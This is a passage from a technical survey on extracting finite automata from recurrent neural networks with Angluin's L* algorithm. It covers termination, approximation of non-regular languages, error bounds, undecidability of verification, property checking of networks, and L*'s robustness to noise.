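The third method makes the language finite and therefore regular, but the automaton is larger because it must also count the letters it has read in order to reject balanced words that are too long. Santean, Campeanu and Yu (2001), in *Minimal Cover-Automata for Finite Languages*, note that a smallest cover automaton is usually smaller than the smallest DFA for the finite language itself, so they use cover automata to save space.

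All three methods that end can still take too much computation. For palindromes over two letters, an automaton that is right up to 20 letters needs at least 2,047 states, and a network that behaves almost randomly could require about 130,000. The equivalence test is exact only if the teacher tries every word up to the limit. With two letters and a limit of 20, there are about 2.1 million such words, which a small network can classify quickly. With the 28 letters of Weiss and colleagues' parentheses networks, there are 17.8 million words of up to five letters, and these cover only two levels of nesting. Up to ten letters, there are about 307 trillion, so the teacher would have to go back to sampling and could accept a wrong automaton.

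## Can L* stop on a network whose language is not regular?

L* can stop on such a network because it stops as soon as the teacher accepts a hypothesis, and a teacher that tests hypotheses on a limited number of words can accept a wrong one. A finished run therefore shows only that the last test found no disagreement between the hypothesis and the network. The network's language may still be non-regular, because a small DFA can agree with a non-regular language on almost every word the test is likely to draw.

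### A close DFA always exists

A DFA's error is the probability that it disagrees with the network on a word drawn from a fixed distribution. For any language, any such distribution and any ε above zero, some DFA has an error of at most ε.

The proof uses the fact that the probabilities of all word lengths add up to 1. So for some length N, words of more than N letters have a total probability of at most ε. Only finitely many words have N letters or fewer, so a DFA can store the right answer for each of them. This DFA can be wrong only about longer words, so its error is at most ε. The proof assumes nothing about the language, so it works even if the network's answers are effectively random.

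Mayr states the opposite in a remark on whether users could simply run L* with looser limits. Mayr writes that the network's language may not be regular, and that there is then no guarantee that any DFA meets the requested error. But the test draws its words from one distribution, and a close DFA exists for that distribution. Mayr's claim would be true if a single DFA had to be close under every distribution, because every DFA misclassifies some word when the language is not regular, and a distribution that always produces that word gives the DFA an error of 1. Mayr's practical conclusion still holds for a different reason, since the close DFA may need more states than any limit the user has set.

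### How large it has to be

A DFA that is right about all words of up to N letters needs A(N) states, where A is the automaticity of the language. N depends on how quickly long words become rare. The table compares two distributions. In the first, a program writes each word at random, ending it with probability 1/11 before each letter, so the average length is 10. In the second, a word has m or more letters with probability 1/m.

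| Word lengths | ε | N | States for balanced parentheses | States for palindromes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 10 | 5% | 31 | 17 | at least 65,535 |
| Average of 10 | 1% | 48 | 26 | at least 33,554,431 |
| Probability 1/m of m or more letters | 5% | 19 | 11 | at least 1,023 |
| Probability 1/m of m or more letters | 1% | 99 | 51 | at least 1.1 × 10^15 |

A smaller DFA may also be close enough, because it can be wrong about some short words. But if the language is not regular, no fixed number of states is enough for every distribution, even if we allow an error of 49%.

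To see why, fix a number q and imagine a game in which one player picks a word and the other picks a DFA with at most q states. The first player wins if the DFA misclassifies the word. Suppose that for every distribution over words, some such DFA had an error of at most 49%. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player could then choose DFAs at random so that, for any given word, the chosen DFA would misclassify it at most 49% of the time. A majority vote among these DFAs, weighted by their probabilities, would classify every word correctly. Since there are only finitely many DFAs with at most q states, one larger DFA could run them all in parallel and take the vote, so the language would be regular.

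Any useful bound on the size must therefore assume something about the distribution and the language together. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, assumes that the number of states grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. Ignoring computing time, a number of random words roughly proportional to 1/ε³ is then enough for a learner that weighs a DFA's mistakes against its size.

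Marzouk does not prove the assumption for trained networks, and it can fail. If the network's answers are effectively random and the average word length is 10, the DFA must correctly classify words about seven letters longer to halve its error. Each extra letter roughly doubles the number of states, so the DFA becomes about a hundred times larger.

Marzouk also considers a learner that receives the most probable words with the network's answers. If the probability of long words falls exponentially with length, any DFA that agrees with the network on enough of these words has an error of at most ε. For an average length of 10 and an ε of 5%, the proof requires as many words as there are with fewer than 32 letters, which is about 4.3 billion for a two-letter alphabet and 7.5 × 10^44 for a 28-letter one. Marzouk calls this a worst case because it treats all words of the same length as equally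 likely, but a simple random test does the same.

### With a fixed sample size, L* stops with probability one

Suppose the teacher draws s words from the same distribution at every equivalence query and accepts the hypothesis if it agrees with the network on all of them. Then Angluin's L* stops with probability one, whatever the network's language.

Let N be a length such that a random word has at most N letters with some probability p above zero. A word is short if it has at most N letters, and F is the number of short words. In every round, the sample contains only short words with the same probability, p^s. If the run went on forever, there would with probability one be infinitely many such samples. Each would have to contain a counterexample, since otherwise the teacher would have accepted. But L* never receives the same counterexample twice, because it records each one in its table.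 After at most F such samples, no short counterexamples remain, and the next sample of only short words ends the run.

The proof also gives a bound on the average number of rounds, (F + 1)/p^s, but it is usually too large to be useful in practice. For two letters, an average length of 10 and samples of 74 words, the best choice of N is 24, which gives a bound of about 43 billion rounds. Most runs would end much sooner, because the hypotheses usually improve long before L* has seen every short word.

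The proof depends on Angluin's way of handling counterexamples. A learner that takes only one prefix and one suffix from a counterexample may misclassify the same word again in the next round.

L* can also stop on a poor hypothesis by luck. A hypothesis with an error of 5% passes a test of 74 words about 2.2% of the time. If L* proposes 31 such hypotheses, the chance that at least one passes is slightly more than half. Angluin's test therefore uses larger samples in later rounds.

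### Samples that grow with each round

With ε and δ both at 0.05, Angluin's formula adds about 14 words to the sample in each round. The probability that a sample contains only short words then falls so quickly that its sum over all rounds is finite. Therefore, with probability one, only finitely many samples contain only short words. The proof above may need F + 1 such samples, so it no longer works.

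The larger samples do improve the hypotheses. Suppose the teacher returns the shortest disagreement in its sample, and the run never ends. For any N, all but finitely many samples contain every word of up to N letters that has a positive probability. If a hypothesis is wrong about one of these words, the teacher returns a counterexample of at most N letters, which can happen only finitely often. So from some round on, every hypothesis is right about all of these words. Since this holds for every N, the error tends to zero.

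Whether the run ends then depends on whether the error falls faster than the samples grow. For example, if the error of the i-th hypothesis never fell below 1/√i, the i-th sample would contain at least about 14√i disagreements on average. There would be a positive chance that every sample contained at least one, in which case L* would never stop.

On balanced parentheses the error falls fast enough if the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample. Hypothesis k is then right about all words of up to 2k − 1 letters, so its error is at most the probability of a word with 2k letters or more. But a random sample may not contain a shortest counterexample, and then this bound can fail. For example, if the first counterexample is `(()` instead of `))`, the second hypothesis wrongly accepts `)))`, which has only three letters.

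A weaker bound holds whatever counterexamples the teacher returns: hypothesis k is right about all words of up to k letters.

- Each suffix in E balances prefixes of one depth only, or none at all. L* also keeps every ending of a suffix in E, so if one suffix balances depth m, others balance every smaller depth.
- Let m be the greatest depth that a suffix in E balances. The hypothesis has one state for each depth from 0 to m and one more for all other prefixes, which makes m + 2 states.
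- This last state is either a true sink or behaves like depth m + 1. In the second case the hypothesis wrongly accepts m + 2 closing parentheses, but it is right about all shorter words.
- Hypothesis k has at least k + 1 states, so m + 1 is at least k.

L* can therefore continue past its k-th equivalence query only if the k-th sample contains a word of more than k letters. If the average word length is finite, the probability of this tends to zero as k grows, even though the samples get larger. L* therefore stops with probability one. If the average length is 10 letters, the chance that L* continues is less than 10% after the 100th query and at most about 0.1% after the 150th.

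In practice L* would stop much earlier. The next table assumes the same random words, an alphabet of only the two parentheses, and the same hypotheses that L* proposes in the run worked out by hand.

| Hypothesis | States | Error | Words in the sample | Chance that the test finds no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 26% | 74 | less than one in a billion |
| 2 | 3 | 1.4% | 88 | 30% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5% | 102 | 57% |
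| 4 | 5 | 0.2% | 116 | 77% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.09% | 130 | 89% |

The teacher accepts one of these five hypotheses with a probability of more than 99%. If it accepts the second, L* stops with a three-state DFA for repeated pairs such as `()()()`, although the network's language is not regular. This DFA's error is within the requested 5%, but so is the 3.7% error of a DFA that accepts only the empty word.

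### Early acceptance on trained networks

Weiss and colleagues tested how hard it is to find counterexamples at random on their two parentheses networks. Their random teacher tried up to 1,000 words of one letter, then up to 1,000 of two letters, and so on until it found a disagreement. On the GRU, it found `))` in 0.4 seconds and `(()i)ma` after another 32.6 seconds, but nothing more within the 400-second limit. On the LSTM, it found three counterexamples, the third of which was 24 letters long and took 231.5 seconds to find.

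The automata reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM, compared with depth 8 for the teacher that used the hidden states. They agreed with their networks on 87% and 94% of the training words.

The random teacher was slow because nested parentheses are rare in random words over 28 letters. Only about one in 22,000 seven-letter words is balanced and has a depth of at least 2, so a sample of 1,000 random seven-letter words has less than a 5% chance of containing one. This teacher kept searching until time ran out, so it never accepted a hypothesis. A teacher with a fixed sample size would very probably have accepted one of these shallow automata, and both runs would have counted as finished.

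The same happened with the network trained on e-mail addresses. Weiss and colleagues gave the random teacher one correct address as a first counterexample. The teacher found no others in 400 seconds, not even a mistake as simple as `25.net`.

But a test based on hidden states can also accept too early. At first, it treats all hidden states as a single region, so its finite model of the network is as crude as L*'s first hypothesis. Both reflect only the network's outputs on very short words, so they can agree while both are wrong. To guard against this, Weiss and colleagues normally make the first split of the hidden-state space along up to ten dimensions at once. They also check some extra words before accepting a hypothesis, either 100 random ones or one accepted and one rejected example.

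They removed both safeguards and repeated the runs on their 180 networks trained on random regular languages. The networks fell into 18 groups of ten. In 17 of them, the final automata had between 1.7 and 2.5 states on average, although the targets had five or ten. In 11 groups the teacher found no counterexamples. The automata agreed with their networks on only 55% to 74% of random ten-letter words.

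For the ten largest LSTMs with ten-state targets, L* without the safeguards took 0.16 seconds and returned automata with 1.7 states on average. With the safeguards, it took about 16 seconds and returned ten-state automata with full agreement. The networks were the same, so the difference came entirely from the teacher.

These targets were regular, so early acceptance is not limited to non-regular languages. On a network whose language is not regular, L* may also run forever with this kind of test, as Weiss and colleagues note. Whether L* stops therefore depends on both the teacher and the network.

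### What happens on long words

A fixed distribution gives long words very little probability, so a DFA can have a small error and still misclassify most of them. We can measure this by the share of all n-letter words that the DFA misclassifies as n grows. This share behaves very differently from one non-regular language to another.

Balanced words become rarer as length increases. They make up 1.6% of all words of 20 parentheses, 0.6% at 40 and 0.16% at 100. *Asymptotic Approximation by Regular Languages* (Sin'ya, 2020) shows that, for even lengths n, their share falls in proportion to n^(−3/2). A one-state DFA that rejects every word, including all the balanced ones, therefore classifies 99.84% of words of length 100 correctly.

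Sin'ya describes a stricter standard by Kappes and Kintala, under which the number of misclassified words must stay below a fixed limit at every length. The DFA that rejects everything fails this standard, because the number of balanced words grows without limit as length increases, even though their share falls. Cordy and Salomaa (2007) also study degrees of approximation by regular languages in *On the existence of regular approximations*.

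Another standard, due to Eisman and Ravikumar, approximates the language by two regular languages, an inner one contained in it and an outer one containing it. The approximation is good if few words are in the outer language but not the inner one. For balanced parentheses, the inner language can be empty. Sin'ya defines the outer one by a DFA that counts opening minus closing parentheses modulo an odd number k and accepts if the result is 0. This DFA has k states, accepts every balanced word and wrongly accepts about 1/k of all long words. With 21 states, it wrongly accepts less than 5% of them, and increasing k makes this fraction as small as we like.

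No single outer DFA can reduce this share to zero. Any sequence of parentheses can occur inside a balanced word, because adding enough opening parentheses before it and closing ones after it balances it. Every sequence therefore occurs inside some word of any regular language that contains all balanced words, and Sin'ya shows that a regular language with this property always contains a positive share of all words.

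Palindromes are also easy to approximate in this sense. A DFA can remember the first k letters and check whether the last k mirror them. It then accepts every palindrome of at least 2k letters, but only one in 2^k of all long words, or about 3% when k = 5. However, a DFA needs at least 2,047 states to classify every word of up to 20 letters correctly. Shallit describes automaticity as a measure of how closely regular languages can approximate a language, but it requires correctness on every word up to a given length, so a language can be hard to approximate by this measure and still be easy if a small share of errors is allowed.

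Eisman and Ravikumar (2011) give the example of finding the number of digits in the square of a whole number. The square of a four-digit number, for instance, has seven digits if the number is at most 3,162 and eight if it is larger. In general, a DFA can compare a number's first four digits with 3162, the first four digits of √10 without the decimal point. This comparison determines the answer except for numbers that begin with exactly these digits, or one in 9,000. The same problem for the product of two numbers is harder, and the paper places it between this example and languages that no DFA can approximate.

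The main example of a language that regular languages cannot approximate is the majority language, which contains the words with more a's than b's. Eisman and Ravikumar (2005), in *Approximate Recognition of Non-regular Languages by Finite Automata*, first showed that no regular language containing it fits it closely. In Sin'ya's restatement, any regular language that contains the whole majority language contains almost all long words. By symmetry, a regular language inside it contains almost no long words.

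Allowing both false positives and false negatives does not help. For every DFA, the share of misclassified words tends to one half, which is no better than guessing. We can see this by cutting a long random word into a short beginning, a very long middle and a short end.

1. After the beginning, the DFA has almost certainly entered a group of states that it can never leave.
2. The middle almost certainly decides which letter has the majority, because the difference between the numbers of a's and b's is typically about √n, far more than the two short parts can change. Either letter is equally likely to win.
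3. The end is long enough to mix the states within the group. For a word of a given length, the chance of ending in an accepting state then depends almost only on which group the DFA has entered, and hardly at all on the middle.

The DFA's answer is therefore almost independent of which letter has the majority, even though the majority language has low automaticity. A DFA with n + 3 states is enough to classify all words of up to n letters correctly. For example, a DFA with 103 states can be right about every word of up to 100 letters, but it still misclassifies nearly half of all sufficiently long words.

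Sin'ya also considers the language of words with more than twice as many a's as b's. These words become rare as length increases, so a DFA that rejects everything classifies almost all long words correctly. But every regular language that contains all of them also contains almost all long words. The language is therefore easy to approximate when measured by the share of errors, but as hard as the majority language when measured by enclosure.

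An LSTM with a single counter could in principle recognise the majority language. If the teacher tested each hypothesis for such a network on a fixed number of sampled words with an average length of 10, L* would stop with probability one. The accepted automaton might agree with the network on nearly all words sampled this way, but it would be wrong about half the time on sufficiently long words.

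## What does an automaton from a run cut short prove about the network?

A cut-off run proves how the network classifies the words in L*'s table and the minimum number of states any DFA needs to accept the network's language. We can also measure how often the partial automaton agrees with the network on words from a chosen distribution. But a cut-off run cannot show whether the network's language is regular, however long it is.

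The partial automaton agrees with the network on every word in the table. Its answers on all other words are only predictions, and if the teacher has refuted the hypothesis, at least one of these predictions is wrong. The automata that Garat and colleagues build from unfinished tables can disagree with the network even on words in the table, because ignoring an inconsistency can make the automaton wrong on one of them.

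### A minimum number of states

If the table has n distinct rows, any DFA for the network's language needs at least n states, as the lecture notes from the University of Oxford prove. Prefixes with different rows belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes, and a DFA needs a separate state for each class.

Anyone can check this minimum using one prefix for each of the n distinct rows, enough suffixes to distinguish the rows, and the network's answers. At most n − 1 suffixes are necessary, because we can start with all n prefixes in one group and keep a suffix only if it splits a group. Each suffix we keep adds at least one group, and there can be at most n groups. For 11 distinct rows, the check requires running the network on at most 110 words, and its result does not depend on the teacher or on L*'s code.

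A table with 11 distinct rows shows that the network does not implement any DFA with ten or fewer states. This rules out, for example, a target DFA with five states.

For example, Mayr's well-trained LSTM had learned to recognise valid sequences of requests to an online shop, and its target DFA has six states. The largest automaton that Bounded-L* returned for it had 13 states, so a DFA for the network's language would need at least 13, and the network has not learned the target exactly. The smaller automata from other runs are consistent with this, because each run proves only a minimum number of states.

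The table that L* was still repairing when the budget ran out can give a higher minimum number of states than the last hypothesis. Each distinct row counts toward that minimum, including the rows of one-letter extensions, even if the table is not closed, as long as L* has filled the cells we compare. In the run on e-mail addresses, L* spent minutes on its table after the last hypothesis, so the unfinished table may well have proved a minimum of more than 134 states.

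The minimum number of states can be high even if the network is rarely wrong. Suppose a network accepts only repetitions of ab and one extra word, abba. The smallest DFA for its language has eight states instead of three, because it has to keep track of whether the word so far is the beginning of abba. In general, one exceptional word of m letters can add up to m + 1 states. A DFA for the network trained on the digits 1 to 5 needs at least 118 states, although that network is hardly ever wrong on random words.

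### Mistakes confirmed on the network

If we know the target language, every word that the network gets wrong is a proven mistake, whatever happens to the run afterwards. For example, the shop network accepts a sequence in which a customer puts a product in the shopping cart, empties the cart and then buys its contents. Most of the automata that Mayr extracted reject this sequence, as the shop's rule requires, so someone who read only those automata would not learn that the network accepts it.

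Often the target is specified only by a property, a rule that every accepted word should obey. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to use unfinished hypotheses to look for violations.

1. L* proposes a hypothesis.
2. A model checker, a program that compares an automaton with a rule, looks for a word that the hypothesis accepts and the rule forbids.
3. If there is such a word, the network classifies it. If the network accepts the word, it violates the rule, and the search has succeeded.
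4. If the network rejects the word, the hypothesis was wrong about it. The word is then a counterexample, and L* uses it to build the next hypothesis.

A violation confirmed this way holds even if L* never finishes. If the forbidden word goes round a loop in the hypothesis, we can look for more violations by repeating the loop's letters and running the network on the longer words. Each longer word that the network accepts is another proven violation, but we can only conjecture that the network accepts such words for every number of repetitions. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, extend the method to certify robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer.

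In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) use L* to learn the set of words that the network accepts but a given rule forbids, rather than the network's language itself. The teacher answers each membership query by running the network on the word and checking the word against the rule. The rule therefore does not have to be regular, and can be a computer program or even another network.

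If the network satisfies the rule, the set of violations is empty, and L*'s first hypothesis is the correct one-state DFA, which rejects every word. This holds even if the network's own language is not regular. If L* enters a 1 in the table, the word for that cell is a violation, and the run can stop there. A counterexample to a hypothesis that rejects everything is also a violation, so the run can stop then too.

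In one experiment, Mayr and colleagues used a network that labels file system logs as normal or abnormal. On a test set of 33,600 logs, it had labelled no abnormal log as normal. Twelve of the 29 log symbols had occurred only in abnormal logs, so they tested the rule that the network should not label any log containing one of these symbols as normal. All ten runs found violations. They found the first one after an average of 5.6 seconds at one setting and 1.3 seconds at the other, while the complete runs took about nine and eight minutes, respectively.

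A run that finds no violation is much weaker evidence. Mayr and colleagues also checked a network trained on two kinds of brackets against the rule that all accepted words must be balanced. They ran the check five times with ε and δ at 0.005. One run found a violation after 90 seconds, and the other four ended almost immediately without finding any. Such a run can only support the claim that violations make up less than 0.5% of the words drawn by the teacher, which is compatible with the violation found in the longer run.

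A violation that an automaton predicts counts as evidence only after we have tested it on the network. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on a model of a car's cruise control, with the rule that no brake event may come before the first `gas` or `acc` event. They extracted seven automata from it, all of which exceeded the state limit, and five predicted violations. But in a sample of two million words, they found no predicted violation that the network accepted, and on-the-fly checking found none either. The predictions may all have been errors of the automata, although such a search cannot prove that the network always obeys the rule.

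### How often the automaton is wrong

To estimate the partial automaton's error, we have to compare it with the network on random words. Mayr derives a limit on the error from the last equivalence test, the one that the automaton failed. Suppose the teacher drew r words and found k disagreements, and let p be the automaton's true error for that distribution. Then the probability of exactly k disagreements is

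C(r, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the r words. Mayr leaves out the factor p^k, which is at most 1, and replaces (1 − p)^(r − k) with the slightly larger e^(−p(r − k)). Setting the result equal to δ and solving for p gives the limit

ε* = (ln C(r, k) − ln δ) / (r − k).

If the true error p were larger than ε*, the probability of k or fewer disagreements would be less than δ. With k or fewer disagreements, the automaton and the network must agree on every word in some set of r − k words. There are C(r, k) ways to choose the set, and the probability of agreement on every word in a given set is (1 − p)^(r − k).

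Suppose δ is 0.05 and the last test used 199 words. If the automaton and the network disagree on three of them, C(199, 3) is 1,293,699 and the limit is (14.07 + 3.00)/196, or about 0.087, so the automaton's error is at most 8.7%, with 95% confidence.

The usual exact binomial limit is much lower, at about 3.9%, the error at which three or fewer disagreements would have a probability of exactly 5%. Both limits are valid, but Mayr's is loose because p^k is far smaller than 1 (about 1/17,000 for an error of 3.9% and three disagreements). If the error were 8.7%, the probability of three or fewer disagreements would be about 0.002%, not 5%.

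| Disagreements in 199 words | Share of the sample | Mayr's limit | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12.7% | 5.2% |

Whether a partial automaton meets the user's requirement can depend on the formula used. With three disagreements, the exact method confirms an error of at most 5% from 153 words, while Mayr's formula requires 384. An automaton with three disagreements in 199 words fails L*'s test, but by the exact limit it probably has the accuracy the user asked for. In Mayr's experiments, the measured errors never exceeded ε*, which is unsurprising for such a loose limit.

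Both calculations assume that the sample had no influence on the choice of automaton. This assumption can fail in several ways.

- A user may compare many hypotheses and keep the one with the fewest disagreements. Suppose 20 hypotheses all have an error of 3.9%, and each is tested on 199 words. Each one has about a 5% chance of showing three or fewer disagreements, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%.
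- If L* has already added a counterexample from the sample to its table, an automaton built from that table has been fitted to the sample.
- With a limit on query length, the counterexample drawn from the sample can determine whether the run ends in that round.
- A teacher that searches the hidden states for disagreements, like the one Weiss and colleagues used, does not draw a random sample at all, so its result says nothing about the error rate.

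It is therefore safer to choose the automaton first and then draw a fresh sample. The fresh sample can also be much larger, because running a network on a few thousand words is usually quick. If the automaton and the network disagree on 150 of 10,000 fresh words, the share is about the same as three in 199, but the exact limit falls from 3.9% to about 1.7%.

The result describes how well the automaton agrees with the network, not with the target. Mayr's badly trained LSTM disagreed with its target on 43% of the test words. If both figures use the same distribution, partial automata within 5% of the network must disagree with the target on at least 38% of words. This disagreement is desirable because an accurate description of a badly trained network should include its errors.

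### Why queries cannot settle whether the language is regular

Any finite set of answers fits both a regular language and a non-regular one. Suppose L* has asked only about words over a and b with at most N letters. The language containing exactly the queried words that the network accepted fits the answers, and it is regular because it is finite. Adding every word a^n b^n with more than N letters gives a non-regular language that still fits, because L* has not asked about any of the added words.

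No other algorithm that relies on membership queries can do better at telling whether the network's language is regular. Any such algorithm makes only finitely many queries before giving a verdict, and some regular language and some non-regular language both fit the answers. It would give the same verdict for both, even if it chose each query based on earlier answers, because the answers would be the same at every step.

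If a perfect teacher accepted a hypothesis, the language would certainly be regular. But a rejection only shows whether one more word is in the language, so no finite number of rejections can prove that the language is not regular.

On an ordinary computer, finite precision makes the network's language regular in any case. In principle, membership queries alone could then confirm a hypothesis by testing every word up to a length that depends on the size of the language's smallest DFA. But the only guaranteed limit on that size is so large that nobody could carry out this test.

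### What access to the weights could add

Someone who can inspect the network's weights and hidden states can sometimes prove what queries cannot. To prove that the language is regular, it is enough to divide the hidden states into parts that serve as the states of an exact DFA, which is the kind of division Blair and Pollack looked for. The division has to hold for all reachable hidden states, not only for the points of a grid.

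One can prove that the language is not regular by showing from the network's update rule that infinitely many prefixes are inequivalent. This works for the halving counter for parentheses if we assume unlimited precision.

The weights can also help prove that a network obeys a rule. One approach, reachability analysis, calculates a region that contains every hidden state the network can reach. If no state in this region violates the rule, the network can never violate it. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, apply it to networks that neuroscientists use as models of decision-making. Mayr and colleagues describe another method, which first turns the recurrent network into an ordinary feed-forward network that computes the same output.

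No such method can work for every network if we assume exact arithmetic. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent network accepts any word at all. The proof is for simple networks with ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. These networks can simulate probabilistic automata, for which the same question was already known to be undecidable. So no algorithm can decide in general whether a network is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects everything. Bollig concludes that most other non-trivial questions about these networks are undecidable too, and that research should look for suitable restrictions or simplifications.

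Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for networks that give each word a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. They compare these networks with automata that also assign probabilities. Marzouk's thesis contains the full proof, which uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given Turing machine ever stops on a given input.

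1. Take an alphabet with the single letter a. A one-state automaton adds another a with probability 1/2 and ends the word with probability 1/2, so it gives the word a^n the probability 1/2^(n + 1).
2. Build a recurrent network that simulates the Turing machine while it reads the word. One of its units stays at 0 until the machine halts and then becomes 1.
3. Connect this unit to the network's output so that it raises the score of the letter a, and let nothing else affect the scores.
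4. As long as the machine is running, the network gives the letter a and the end of the word a probability of 1/2 each, exactly like the automaton. When the machine halts, the probability of a rises to 2/3.

The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that could always test their equivalence would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. For the same reason, no algorithm can compute a distance between networks and automata that is zero only when the two are equivalent.

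We can also adapt this construction to show that, in exact arithmetic, no algorithm can always decide from a network's weights whether its language is regular. The network simulates the machine while counting letters, and accepts a word exactly when it has the form a^n b^n and the machine has halted by the end of the word. If the machine never halts, the language is empty, so it is regular. If the machine halts, the language consists of all sufficiently long words a^n b^n, so it is not regular.

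Limiting the length of the words makes the comparison decidable, but it can still be extremely slow. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that testing equivalence up to a given length is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Their result assumes the length limit is written in binary, so a few digits can specify a very large length.

They also prove that even approximating the largest difference between the two probabilities up to a given length is NP-hard, and their proof also applies to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision. It uses 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. The connection is easiest to see for networks that accept or reject words. A word of n bits can represent the values of n variables, and a network can check the clauses as it reads the word. If the network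 accepts exactly the words that satisfy every clause, it agrees with the DFA that rejects everything only if the formula has no solution. Comparing this network with a one-state automaton on words of n letters is therefore as hard as deciding whether a solution exists.

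## Which automaton should be kept, and how should it be reported?

A run that exceeds its budget leaves several automata to choose from. Each round has produced a hypothesis, and the unfinished table can yield one more. A teacher that divides up the network's hidden states also has its own finite model. The right choice depends on whether the user wants to describe the network, including its mistakes, or to recover the rule it was supposed to learn.

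### The last hypothesis and two alternatives

Weiss and colleagues keep the last hypothesis. They compared it with the automaton their teacher built from the hidden states, on the 40 poorly trained networks from their time-limit experiment. On ten-letter words, the last hypothesis agreed with the network 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the group of networks and the time limit. The teacher's automaton agreed 61% to 68% of the time.

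Size does not explain the gap. For LSTMs with 50 units and a limit of 50 seconds, the teacher's automaton was larger, with 157 states against 116, but its agreement rate was lower, at 66% against 84%. More time did not help, since after 1,000 seconds it had 162 states and an agreement rate of 65%.

Weiss and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the teacher refines its own division only when a conflict yields no counterexample, so L* gains more from each conflict. Second, L* compares prefixes on a growing list of suffixes, which can reveal differences that appear only many letters later, while the teacher's automaton reflects only each state's verdict and immediate transitions.

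The second alternative is to build an automaton from the unfinished table. Garat and colleagues send missing transitions to a rejecting state. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) instead send each missing transition to the state whose rows fit best when time runs out. Their version of L* is for networks that predict the next letter, so the table contains probabilities, and two rows match if their corresponding entries differ by at most a chosen tolerance. It processes the most probable prefixes first, so the missing transitions mostly affect rare words. The automaton still matches the whole table within the tolerance.

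### Incomplete automata and coverage

One can also leave out the missing transitions. Weiss and colleagues did this when they tested an extraction method that Christian Omlin and Lee Giles published in 1996. The method divides the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals and treats each combination of intervals as a state. Even with two intervals per unit, a hidden state of 50 numbers gives 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15, and the search often failed to finish within 500 seconds.

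Weiss and colleagues reported two figures for each incomplete automaton. The first, coverage, is the share of test words for which the automaton has every transition it needs. The second is the agreement rate on the covered words alone.

For LSTMs with 500 units and five-state targets over three letters, the automata had about 60,000 states on average. They covered all 10-letter words, 53% of 50-letter words and 21% of 1,000-letter words. Coverage falls with length because a single missing transition leaves a word without an answer. On the covered words, agreement was 100% at every length. Weiss and colleagues warn that this agreement may be an artefact. With so many states, each hidden state that the search visited may have received its own state, and the words that would have exposed errors were not covered.

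Coverage and the agreement rate on covered words together limit how high or low the overall agreement rate can be once the gaps are filled. For LSTMs with 50 units and ten-state targets, coverage was 44% on words of 100 letters and the agreement rate on covered words was 97%, so the overall rate can be anywhere from about 43% to about 99%. If the network rejects nearly all of the uncovered words, filling the gaps with a rejecting state brings the rate close to the upper end, even though the search provided no information about those words. Anyone who fills the gaps should therefore report the coverage before filling.

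### Counting the run as a failure

Some researchers do not evaluate unfinished automata. In *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*, Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023) compared LSTMs and simple recurrent networks with second-order networks, whose update rule multiplies hidden units by input units. They extracted automata by clustering hidden states, not with L*, but they also obtained very large automata, which took a long time to minimise. They counted a network as unstable if it had not yielded a DFA after 1,500 seconds.

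After long training, extraction succeeded for 6 in 10 LSTMs and 5 in 10 simple networks. When training stopped as soon as a network had been perfect on its validation words for five passes in a row, the figures fell to 4 in 10 and 3 in 10. These success rates are useful for comparing training methods, but they depend on the time limit and do not distinguish an automaton that is nearly always right from one that is no better than guessing.

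### A learner tested on noisy automata

An earlier hypothesis may be better than the last one if the states added later describe only mistakes. Testing whether a learner can filter out mistakes requires a case where both the rule and the mistakes are known. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, created such cases by generating several hundred random DFAs and altering some of their answers. They let the learner query only the altered device, then compared the learned automaton with both that device and the original DFA.

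They disturbed the DFAs in four ways.

- Output noise: the device reverses the DFA's answer on each word with probability p.
- Input noise: the device changes each letter with probability p and gives the DFA's answer for the changed word.
- Counter noise: each letter adds a fixed whole number between −1 and 6 to a running total. The device accepts everything the DFA accepts, and also every word whose total ends at or below zero.
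- Forbidden beginnings: the DFA rejects every word that begins with aaa, but the device accepts each of these words with probability 1/2.

The device makes each random choice once per word, so repeating a query gives the same answer.

The DFAs had 20 to 60 states and alphabets of up to about 20 letters, and random words averaged 99 letters. The learner was Kearns and Vazirani's tree learner, with ε and δ both set to 0.005. Its teacher drew about 1,200 words for the first test and would have drawn about 35,700 for the 250th. The learner stopped after 250 rounds if the teacher had not accepted a hypothesis earlier. Unlike Bounded-L*, it still used the last counterexample to build one more automaton, and it returned that automaton untested.

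Ye and colleagues define the distance between two languages as the probability that they disagree on a random word. Their main measure is the information gain:

information gain = (distance from original DFA to disturbed device) / (distance from original DFA to learned automaton).

A gain above 1 means that the learned automaton is closer to the original than the device that answered the queries is. The table gives some of the averages for the first three kinds of noise.

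| Noise | Device and original disagree | Learned automaton and original disagree | Learned automaton and device disagree | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1% | 12.6% | 13.3% | 0.07 |
| Output | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.57% | 0.75 |
| Output | 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.10% | 15.8 |
| Input | 0.92% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 0.17 |
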